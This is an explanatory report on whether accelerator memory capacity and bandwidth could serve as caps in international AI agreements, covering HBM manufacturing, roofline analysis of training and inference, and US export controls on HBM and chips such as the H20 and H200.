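# Memory capacity and memory bandwidth as limits on AI hardware in international agreements

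## Accelerator memory and what a cap on it would limit

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a package of silicon parts designed for the very large amounts of arithmetic that neural networks need. Some parts do the arithmetic, and others are memory, which holds the numbers and feeds them to the arithmetic units. International agreements to limit advanced AI exist so far only as proposals, most of which would limit the arithmetic, either the total used to train a model or the speed at which a country's chips can perform it. A memory cap, the less familiar alternative, would limit how much accelerator memory a party to the agreement may hold, or the combined speed of that memory.

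### Inside an accelerator

A die is a single piece of silicon circuitry, and the logic die is the one that does the calculations. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and is still the usual point of comparison for AI hardware, has one logic die of 814 square millimetres, according to NVIDIA (2022). That is close to the limit of about 850 square millimetres for a single die, so newer accelerators join several. Nvidia's later Blackwell chip, for example, has two large logic dies, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

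Several units of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic die, five in the H100 and eight in Blackwell. HBM is a kind of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In a desktop machine, the DRAM chips sit some distance from the processor and connect to it through a fairly small number of wires in the circuit board. HBM makers instead pile the DRAM dies on top of one another in a unit called a stack and, as the memory maker Micron describes it, run electrical connections straight up through the silicon. A base die at the bottom of the stack handles the traffic with the processor.

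An HBM3E stack (HBM3E is a recent generation, HBM4 the newest) needs more than a thousand wires to the logic die (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*), and a circuit board cannot carry wires that densely. So the manufacturer mounts the logic die and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slab, usually of silicon, with fine copper wiring. The wires on it are short, which saves time and energy. But the HBM has to sit against the edge of the logic die, and only two of the four edges are free because the other two carry connections out of the package. Memory makers therefore add capacity by making the stacks taller.

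*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a standard server memory module with an HBM4 stack. Each data wire carries 6.4 gigabits per second in both. The module holds 64 gigabytes and delivers 51 gigabytes per second. The stack holds 48 gigabytes but delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, 32 times as much, because its connection is 32 times wider, with 2,048 data wires instead of 64.

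Stacking lowers yield, the share of manufactured dies, stacks or packages that work. Patel and colleagues use a simplified model in which every bond between layers has the same chance of success and one bad bond ruins the stack. If that chance is 99 percent, 0.99⁸ of stacks with eight bonds work, or about 92 percent, and about 89 percent of stacks with twelve bonds do. Real losses are higher because small misalignments that are harmless in a short stack add up in a tall one. Estimating how much HBM a factory has produced from the silicon it used therefore requires knowing or guessing the yield.

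### Capacity, bandwidth and arithmetic speed

Three numbers describe an accelerator well enough for most purposes. Memory capacity is how much data the memory can hold, in gigabytes (GB). Memory bandwidth is how much data can move between memory and logic each second, in terabytes per second (TB/s). Arithmetic speed is how many operations the logic performs each second, in FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. NVIDIA lists a memory capacity of 80 GB and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s for the standard data-centre version of the H100.

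NVIDIA's specification lists the H100's arithmetic speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes the use of sparsity, a feature that doubles the quoted speed by skipping part of the work when a model's numbers contain zeros in a suitable pattern. Without sparsity, the speed is 989 TFLOP/s, the figure most analysts use. Both figures double for 8-bit numbers. An agreement that limits arithmetic speed therefore has to specify the number format and whether the limit assumes sparsity. Memory capacity in gigabytes doesn't depend on the number format, although a shorter format lets more of a model fit.

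FLOP measure an amount of work and FLOP/s measures a rate, so a slow cluster can do as much work as a fast one if it runs for longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that sixteen H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The larger figure is roughly a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Running for longer does not make a model fit into accelerator memory that is too small for it. Its owner would have to shrink the model or keep part of it in slower memory or storage.

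### What the memory holds when a model runs

A language model consists of weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights by processing enormous amounts of text over weeks, and memory has to hold both the weights and the intermediate values used to correct them. Inference is the use of the finished model. The line between the two has blurred because reinforcement learning, now a major part of training, uses inference to produce large numbers of answers, and the model learns from how they score.

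Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the accelerator processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel. Each weight fetched from memory is used in many calculations, so the speed of the logic usually limits the work. In the second, decode, the accelerator writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. It has to fetch the weights again for each token.

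A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 70 of an H100's 80 GB. Reading 70 GB at 3.35 TB/s takes about 21 milliseconds. If the model uses every parameter for each token, the chip can generate at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user, and a faster logic die would not raise that limit.

Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together, so that one pass over the weights yields a token for each of them. But each user normally needs a separate KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has processed so far. The cache saves the accelerator from reprocessing the whole conversation at every token, but it grows with the length of the text. With long texts it can take up more memory than the weights, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Because the accelerator rereads the cache at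 every step, this part of decode stays limited by bandwidth however many users share the chip. Whether memory or logic limits a whole workload depends on its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches.

### What a hardware cap is

A cap in an international agreement needs a quantity to limit, a unit, a ceiling, and a counting method that the other side will trust. Scher and colleagues draw on arms control for precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and its parties supplied inventories of their large ships with the tonnage of each. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Tonnage was an imperfect measure of fighting power, but it tracked fighting power closely enough to be worth limiting. Memory would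 likewise have to track whatever the agreement aims to limit.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an AI agreement can express its threshold in FLOP or in FLOP/s. It also separates the agreement's rules from the institution that enforces them and from the technical means of checking compliance, such as chip tracking and inspections. The ceiling is one of the rules, and its effectiveness is limited by how well compliance can be checked.

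A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would require any cluster of chips above sixteen H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one H100. The rule would also cover any cluster with more accelerator memory than sixteen H100s, which is 1,280 GB. Each party would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The threshold triggers monitoring and is not a national ceiling, but the rules have all the parts of a cap.

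How many H100-equivalents a chip counts as depends heavily on whether it is measured by arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth or memory capacity, which would matter to negotiators from different countries. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 at 8 bits, according to Epoch AI. Its bandwidth is 4 TB/s, and its larger version has 144 GB of memory. The larger version therefore counts as about half an H100-equivalent by arithmetic speed, 1.2 by bandwidth and 1.8 by capacity.

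### Why memory is a candidate

One attraction of capping HBM is that it is a separate product. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains that memory companies make the stacks in their own factories, and a later packaging step joins them to the logic die. It estimates that HBM now accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. An inspector could in principle count stacks as they leave the memory factory, count them again where packaging firms mount them, and compare the totals. The drawback is that stacks shipped separately can be lost or diverted on the way.

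High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also has few producers. Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026), in *High Bandwidth Memory*, a primer from the research institute RAND, count three at a globally competitive scale and place the critical manufacturing in a handful of facilities in East Asia. Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of concentration makes it feasible to monitor production. Their argument covers the whole supply chain, though, and parts of that chain are more concentrated than memory. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. The small number of suppliers is therefore a good reason to think inspectors could count HBM, but a rather weak reason to count it instead of logic dies.

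HBM is also scarce. SK Hynix, the leading producer, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*) and has reportedly already sold its output through 2029 (Schoon 2026, *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*). A seller has some interest in predicting a shortage, but buyers are acting as if the forecast were true. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory of its next flagship chip because of cost and limited supply. HBM is currently the main limit on how many accelerators Huawei can make.

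Scarcity makes it expensive to cheat on a cap, because a party secretly exceeding its ceiling would have to compete with other buyers for memory stacks. But shortages end, so an agreement meant to last for decades would also have to work when memory is plentiful. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) finds that demand for HBM has caused memory shortages across industries, and also identifies a risk of overcapacity later.

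### The premises of the case

Put together, the case for a memory cap needs something like six premises.

1. Memory limits AI more tightly than arithmetic does. Decode is the best evidence for this. Scher and colleagues disagree about the overall picture: they include memory in their threshold, mainly to stop illicit training across many small clusters, but they judge that it matters less than operations per second.

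2. A clear unit exists. Gigabytes and terabytes per second are both well defined. The difficulty is that a chip designer can raise one without raising the other, so an agreement has to choose between them or limit both.

3. Inspectors can count the substitutes. HBM is only one kind of memory, and accelerators can run on others at some loss of speed. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei already does this in the 950PR, a chip for prefill that probably uses something close to the low-power memory found in phones.

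4. Algorithms do not erode the cap too fast. If developers learn to run the same model in half the memory, the ceiling has in effect doubled.

5. Inspectors can count memory reliably, both as it leaves the factory and after installation. To justify changing the quantity, they should also find it easier to count than FLOP.

6. The burden is acceptable to both sides. Any agreement that matters would have to include the United States and China, and China has far less access to HBM, so the same ceiling would not cost them the same.

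One of these premises could fail without the others failing. If arithmetic turns out to be the tighter limit, a memory limit could still be useful as a second check alongside a limit on FLOP/s, which is close to its role in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Uncounted substitutes would do more damage, because chip designers would switch to another kind of memory and AI development would continue while the agreement limited only one semiconductor product.

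## Does memory limit AI more tightly than arithmetic?

Memory is usually the tighter limit when a finished language model writes answers, while arithmetic is the tighter limit in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning mixes the two kinds of work, and its growth has made it less clear than it was a few years ago which limit is tighter for training as a whole.

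### The balance point of a chip

The usual test is the roofline model, which gives a chip two speed limits, one for calculating and one for fetching data. The formula in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* for the highest speed a workload can reach is

min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth and I is the arithmetic intensity of the workload, in operations per byte fetched. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line climbs and then goes flat like a roof. The bend comes where I equals P/B. For the H100, 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second gives about 295 operations per byte. A workload below that figure waits for memory, and a faster logic die would not help it. Above that figure, faster memory would not help.

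The balance point varies considerably, even between chips with almost the same name. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) calculates 214 for the H100 NVL, a version with 94 GB of memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) gives about 206 for the H200, which combines the H100's logic with faster memory. The 64 GB version of the H100 used in *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) has the full 989 TFLOP/s but only 1.62 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so its balance point is about 610. The same workload can therefore be limited by memory bandwidth on one of these chips and by arithmetic on another.

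### Decode for one user and for many

A model with 32 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each takes up 64 GB, so it fits on one H100. Generating each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 64 billion operations. The chip could do that arithmetic in 0.065 milliseconds, but reading the 64 GB from memory takes at least 19 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip therefore uses about 0.3 percent of its peak arithmetic. In roofline terms, each two-byte weight supports two operations, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte, far below the balance point of 295.

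Batching raises the intensity, because each extra user adds two operations per weight without fetching the weights again. With 32 users, the chip reaches about 11 percent of its peak arithmetic, and reaching the balance point would take about 295. Storing the model in 8 bits doesn't change the number of users needed, because it halves the bytes but the H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

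Real batches fall short of this, partly because each user's KV cache takes up memory. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *TileLens* that memory capacity then limits how much batching can gain. Siavashi and colleagues reached this limit with Qwen3-32B, a model of the size in the example. Their 94 GB chip had room for 32 users with texts of 2,048 tokens, but only four with texts of 16,384 tokens. So memory capacity affects how much of a chip's arithmetic an operator can use, even where bandwidth sets the speed of each step.

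Batching does not raise the intensity of attention, the step that reads each user's cache. Recasens and colleagues found that attention in the model Mistral-7B stayed at about 4 operations per byte as they raised the number of users or the length of the texts. The figure follows from the model's design, in which four parts of the attention calculation share each cached number. This intensity is far below the balance point of every chip mentioned above.

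Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt uses each fetched weight for all the tokens, so its main calculations have an intensity near 2,000, well above the balance point. In the Microsoft Research report *FengHuang*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) estimate that decode in the model Qwen3 needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. They add that newer models are moving some prefill work towards the memory limit too, because they use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, lowering the clock speed of an H200 slows prefill, but the main decode calculations are limited by memory at any clock speed.

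### Measurements on real serving software

Siavashi and colleagues timed Qwen3-32B on an H100 NVL running vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. With one user and a text of about 32,000 tokens, the chip produced a token every 22.9 milliseconds. At the chip's peak bandwidth, reading the weights takes about 16 milliseconds and reading the cache about 2 more, so the roofline model's estimate of 18 milliseconds is quite close. With 32 users and much shorter texts, the chip produced a token every 0.98 milliseconds across all users, about 23 times the single-user rate. Even then, at 64 billion operations per token, it used only about 8 percent of its peak arithmetic rate.

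Their hardware counters show a similar pattern across four models. In the main matrix multiplications, prefill reached 92 percent of the chip's peak throughput on average. Decode with one to eight users reached 7.9 percent, while using about 64 percent of the memory bandwidth. Even the 7.9 percent overstates the useful arithmetic, because the H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of at least 64 rows. With one user, 63 of those rows are padding, which the counter records as work.

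Recasens and colleagues tested larger batches. During decode with Mistral-7B, their H100 used about 80 percent of its memory bandwidth on average, with peaks near 100 percent, while its matrix-multiplying units were active less than 30 percent of the time. When they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 258, attention's bandwidth use rose from 28 to 92 percent, but its arithmetic speed rose only from 1.8 to 5.9 TFLOP/s. Their chip has half the usual bandwidth of an H100, so it reaches the memory limit early. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reported heavy memory reading and less than 20 percent use of the arithmetic units through most of each decode step.

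Recasens and colleagues found that extra memory capacity stopped helping once the memory bandwidth was fully used. For some small models, they could leave up to 55 GB of the chip's memory unused with little loss of output. This is a reason to consider capacity and bandwidth separately when asking whether memory is the limit.

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran a 7-billion-parameter model for one user on four Nvidia chips. The L4, a cheap chip with 0.3 TB/s of bandwidth, generated tokens at 81 percent of the speed its bandwidth allows. The H100 reached only 27 percent, so it was only about four times as fast as the L4 despite having eleven times the bandwidth. Part of the loss was the time the host computer took to launch each small calculation, and launching them all together made the H100 about 26 percent faster. A bandwidth cap would therefore slow small models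 with few users by less than the cap's size suggests.

Very large batches are the other complication. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study, finds that bandwidth heavily limits decode in nearly all cases, with at most 1 percent of the arithmetic capacity in use when batches are small. But for DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short texts, arithmetic became the limit in all three of the DRAM designs it modelled. The effect faded as the texts grew longer. A company that serves short chats to millions of people could therefore be short of arithmetic, while one that runs agents on long tasks would be short of memory. The profiling studies above all used fairly small models on single chips, so they provide little evidence about the first kind of company.

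### The memory wall

Arithmetic speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth, a trend engineers call the memory wall. Ma and Patterson illustrate it with Nvidia's chips, whose arithmetic speed rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold. Those speeds are for 64-bit numbers, which AI hardly uses. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that arithmetic speed for 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, or grew by about 62 percent a year, while HBM raised bandwidth by 26.8 percent a year. If both rates held, the balance point would double about every three years and more workloads would fall below it.

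The recent trend is milder than that. From the A100 of 2020 to the current B200, arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold and bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, so the balance point has not quite doubled. Manufacturers can also lower it by attaching better memory to the same logic, as with the H200, so how far the memory wall rises depends partly on the price of memory.

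Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks and denser dies are harder to make and package. The price of DDR4, the ordinary memory in servers, fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the prices of the two kinds to keep diverging in the long run. They also note that DRAM is improving more slowly. Quadrupling the capacity of a die used to take three to six years, but quadrupling it from the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten.

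Rising memory prices are consistent with memory being the scarcer input, but they are weaker evidence than the profiling. HBM prices would also rise if demand for accelerators exceeded what memory factories could supply, whatever people used the accelerators for.

Ma and Patterson conclude that today's accelerators, with their very large and fast logic dies, are poorly suited to decode, and they recommend research on memory and networking instead of more arithmetic. They make an exception for diffusion, which generates all the tokens together, then refines them in several passes, and needs only extra arithmetic. Most language models still write one token at a time. If that changed, much of the case that memory limits inference would no longer hold.

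### Pre-training

Training needs more memory per parameter than inference does. The standard recipe combines 16-bit arithmetic with Adam, a procedure that turns the model's errors into corrections. For each parameter, the chips store:

- 2 bytes for the weight;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the error's effect;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight;
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps.

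At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB of memory. Two hundred H100s have that much in total, though they would also need room for intermediate results from the text they are processing.

Those 200 chips could hold the model, but they could not train it in any useful time. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the model uses all its parameters for every token and learns from 20 trillion tokens, training takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each H100 sustained 40 percent of its peak speed, 200 of them would need about 48 years and 20,000 would need about six months. Developers of the largest models use tens of thousands of chips, and a cluster of 20,000 H100s has a hundred times the memory that this model's training state requires.

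No chip can hold 16 TB, so developers spread the state over many. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every chip has a full copy of the model and works on different text, and the chips then average their gradients. Sharding removes the duplication by having each chip permanently store only a slice of the weights, gradients and averages, and fetch the other slices from other chips when it needs them. Developers can also split each layer's matrices among several chips, or give different layers to different chips. Large training runs combine these methods. Spread evenly over 20,000 chips, 16 TB comes to 0.8 GB each, which leaves most of each chip's memory free for other uses.

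Splitting a training run across chips creates traffic between them. In a typical H100 cluster, each chip has a network link of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB per second, which is about one sixty-seventh of its HBM bandwidth. Faster links join small groups of chips, but a large run still has to exchange gradients across the slower network. The network becomes the limit if this exchange takes longer than the calculations that can run at the same time.

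As in prefill, memory bandwidth is seldom the limit in pre-training, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight it fetches in many calculations. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares training with decode. In training, processing 32 times as much text at once takes a chip 32 times as long, because its arithmetic units are already busy. In decode, a batch 32 times as large takes only 2.32 times as long, because the chip was spending most of its time fetching weights that the added users can share.

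The margin between the two limits can be narrower than in the trillion-parameter example, because a mixture-of-experts model keeps all its parameters in memory but does arithmetic with only a few of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state would fill 134 H100s, and at 40 percent of peak those chips could do the arithmetic in a little under two years. DeepSeek needed less memory because it used some 8-bit numbers. Arithmetic is still the tighter limit for anyone who wants the model within a few months, but by a factor of perhaps ten instead of a hundred.

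The other case is a very small cluster that runs for a long time. Sixteen H100s, the size at which monitoring would begin in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, can hold the training state of an 80-billion-parameter model. With 20 tokens of text per parameter, as in the earlier example, training that model would take about 7.7 × 10²³ operations, or roughly a year and a half at the speed assumed in the draft treaty. A violator willing to train for that long on 16 chips would therefore reach the limits of memory and time at about the same model size. In larger clusters, time runs out first, because the memory a model needs grows in proportion to its parameters, while the arithmetic grows with their square if the amount of text grows in proportion too.

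### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes decode part of training, because the model has to generate new answers after every weight update. Researchers call this stage the rollout.

Rollouts take up most of the training time in reinforcement learning. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that they took 65 to 72 percent of each training step in two settings. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured 58 to 71 percent, with a mean of 64, over the first 20 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70 percent for answers of up to 16,000 tokens and identifies limited HBM bandwidth as the main constraint on writing them. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier measurements of about 70 and 85 percent, and of over 90 percent for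 long answers.

If rollouts take 70 percent of the time in a reinforcement learning step and their speed depends entirely on bandwidth, halving the bandwidth makes the step 70 percent longer, while halving the arithmetic speed makes it at most 30 percent longer. A limit on bandwidth would then slow reinforcement learning more than a comparable limit on arithmetic, whereas the opposite is true of pre-training.

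Both figures are upper bounds, because some of the rollout time is spent waiting. In one step that *EfficientRollout* examined, 99 percent of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. So for three quarters of the rollout, the chips were writing at most 1 percent of the answers. With so few requests, decode gets the least use out of each byte it fetches, and launch delays like those Chen measured can also slow it. Developers can recover part of this time without better hardware by starting the next round of writing before the last answers are finished.

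Reinforcement learning also needs more memory capacity than either training the model or running it does separately. *NgramRL* (2026) describes how the model, its gradients, the optimiser state and the KV cache all take up space in the same memory. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the training state alone takes about 512 GB, while running the model takes 64 GB. A developer can train and run the model on separate chips, but then needs two copies of the weights.

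Where these studies give a model size, it is between 7 and 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading companies' models. The same mechanism should apply to larger models, since they also generate one token at a time, and the companies' reasoning models generate very long answers. How much of a frontier model's training is limited by memory depends on the share of total computing that goes to reinforcement learning, which companies mostly keep secret.

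### Where each side is right

Scher and colleagues think HBM matters less than operations per second, in large part because they want to stop the training of more capable models while people go on using existing ones. They limit the total operations in a training run, and a limit on the speed of unmonitored chips then makes a forbidden run too slow to be worth attempting. The numbers support their view for pre-training, except for very small clusters.

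Limits based on arithmetic are less suited to reinforcement learning. A limit on total operations still applies, since every operation counts however slowly a chip performs it. But a cluster's arithmetic speed is a poor predictor of how quickly it can do this kind of training. In the rollout stage, where memory bandwidth limits speed, Huawei's Ascend 950DT should be roughly as useful as an H100, yet a threshold set in H100-equivalents of arithmetic would let a country have twice as many 950DTs as H100s.

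The case for limiting memory is strongest when the concern is how many copies of a capable model a country can run, for instance as cyberattackers or automated researchers. These copies spend most of their time in decode, often on long texts. Memory bandwidth limits how fast they work, and memory capacity limits how many can share a chip. An agreement that limited only arithmetic would leave out much of what determines how many copies a country can run. If the aim is instead to stop larger pre-training runs, a memory cap would add little to a limit on FLOP/s.

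## Memory limits in export rules and treaty proposals

U.S. export rules already limit accelerator memory. They restrict separate HBM stacks by bandwidth per unit of area and, since January 2026, have capped the total memory bandwidth of finished accelerators intended for export to China. No treaty limits memory yet, but one draft treaty uses memory capacity to help decide which clusters inspectors would monitor.

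### HBM sold as separate stacks

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, introduced the control on HBM in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule requires a licence to send HBM stacks to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. It can also apply to stacks made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Without this provision the rule would have little effect, because two of the three large HBM makers are South Korean. Sellers had to comply by 31 December, but Chinese firms had already stockpiled HBM by then.

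The Bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because fast logic dies need memory that can keep up with them, and because China's own accelerators relied on imported HBM. Cutting off the supply would therefore slow China's efforts to make AI chips at home.

The rule measures what it calls memory bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a stack in GB/s divided by its area in square millimetres. The five stacks in an H100 share 3,350 GB/s, or 670 GB/s each. A stack of that generation measures about 11 by 11 millimetres, so its density is

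670 / 121 ≈ 5.5 GB/s per square millimetre.

An HBM stack needs an export licence if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The US Bureau of Industry and Security noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that figure. Ordinary DRAM falls below it. For example, a chip of GDDR6, a common graphics memory, delivers about 64 GB/s from a package of about 168 square millimetres, or about 0.4 GB/s per square millimetre.

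The Bureau says it did not simply limit the bandwidth of each stack because chip designers could then use a larger number of smaller stacks at little extra cost. Under a limit of 400 GB/s per stack, for example, a manufacturer could replace each of the H100's stacks with two of half the size and 335 GB/s each. None of the new stacks would need a licence, even though their bandwidth density would still be 5.5.

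Bandwidth density works well for deciding which products a rule covers, but it cannot measure how much of a product a country has, because a thousand identical stacks have the same density as one. A national cap could use density to define HBM, but it would need to set the total in gigabytes of capacity or terabytes per second of bandwidth. Bandwidth density also does not reflect capacity. A stack with twelve DRAM dies holds 50% more data than a stack with eight dies of the same kind, even though both have the same area and the same connection to the logic die.

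The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some sales without a licence if the memory's bandwidth density is below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM2, an old generation, meets this limit because it delivers about 256 GB/s from 92 square millimetres, a density of 2.8. Its successor, HBM2E, exceeds the limit with a density of about 4.2.

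The exemption also requires the seller to have its headquarters in the United States or a partner country, the buyer to be the company that designed the finished chip, and the stacks to go straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't take part, and the finished chips must stay within limits on arithmetic speed.

A packaging firm from a trusted country only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the right designer. Any other firm has to send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks inside them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice to exporters, this lets the seller confirm that no stacks have gone to unauthorised users. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1 percent, the seller has to resolve the discrepancy before sending the chips on or shipping more stacks.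 A seller that can't resolve it must report it to the Bureau within 60 days.

This is a small working example of memory accounting, and the 1 percent tolerance is strict. Some packages fail during production, and the memory stacks in them never end up in finished chips. If 2 percent of packages fail, honest losses alone exceed the tolerance. An inspector using this count would need to see the scrap as well as the finished chips.

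The December 2024 rule also changed the test for which DRAM factories face export controls. The US restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese plants that produce advanced chips, and DRAM had previously counted as advanced if its smallest features were 18 nanometres or less. But DRAM makers could fit more memory into the same area without shrinking those features, by redesigning the memory cell or stacking dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore redefined advanced DRAM as having a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a capacity above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

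Memory definitions are easy to get wrong. The December text set the limit in gigabits, but an accompanying note measured density in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. One of the H100's 16 GB stacks has about 1.1 gigabits per square millimetre, far above the limit. In gigabytes the figure is 0.13, which is below the limit, so following the note could exclude HBM, which the new definition was partly meant to cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified parts of the December rule the following month.

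### The H20

The control on memory stacks stops applying once a manufacturer has packaged them with a logic die whose main job is processing. Other rules then cover the accelerator as a whole. In 2024, those rules were based on two measures of arithmetic performance. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, and performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic die.

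Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under these rules. The chip performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Its performance density is about 2.9. The rules required a licence to export a chip to China if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20 was just below the TPP threshold in the first case and the performance density threshold in the second.

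The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but about 120 percent of its memory capacity and bandwidth, with 96 GB and 4 TB/s. A 70-billion-parameter model that an H100 can run for one user at up to 48 tokens per second can reach 57 on an H20. The H20 is much slower at prefill, which depends on arithmetic speed. It would have been a poor substitute for a company training a large model from scratch, but a good one for a company serving a finished model or generating answers for reinforcement learning.

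The rules also treated HBM differently depending on whether it was sold separately or inside a finished chip. After December 2024, selling a modern HBM stack to a Chinese chip designer required a licence, but Nvidia could sell H20s containing such stacks to China without one. The Bureau had argued that the limits on finished chips were enough to address the memory inside them, but the H20 fell below those limits, so they did not restrict its memory.

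In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

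The H20 is good evidence that a rule based on arithmetic performance can miss a useful accelerator, but weaker evidence for a memory cap. The US government restricted the chip by adding bandwidth to an export rule that was otherwise still based on arithmetic performance, and it let sales resume a few months later.

### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau had normally refused licences for these exports. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

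The Bureau gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and the thresholds are only slightly above the MI325X's specifications. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, while Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both thresholds. The Bureau therefore seems to have set the thresholds to fit particular products rather than by estimating how much bandwidth would be dangerous. A chip at both limits would have a balance point of about 200 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100.

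A successor to the H20 with very fast memory could no longer qualify just by having a very low TPP. But the bandwidth limit is almost twice the H100's bandwidth, so it still allows chips that would be excellent at decode.

The rule defines total DRAM bandwidth more carefully than the December 2024 text did. It counts all bandwidth between the chip and any DRAM, whether that is HBM in the package or other DRAM outside it, such as GDDR. The only exception is memory that the chip reaches through an interconnect, if the applicant has already counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, so each connection counts toward one total or the other. The definition doesn't cover SRAM on the logic die. Applicants have to report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no limit on it.

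They also have to report capacity, but only for DRAM inside the package. The rule sets no ceiling on capacity, so a manufacturer could double a chip's memory capacity and the chip would still qualify if its bandwidth and arithmetic performance stayed the same.

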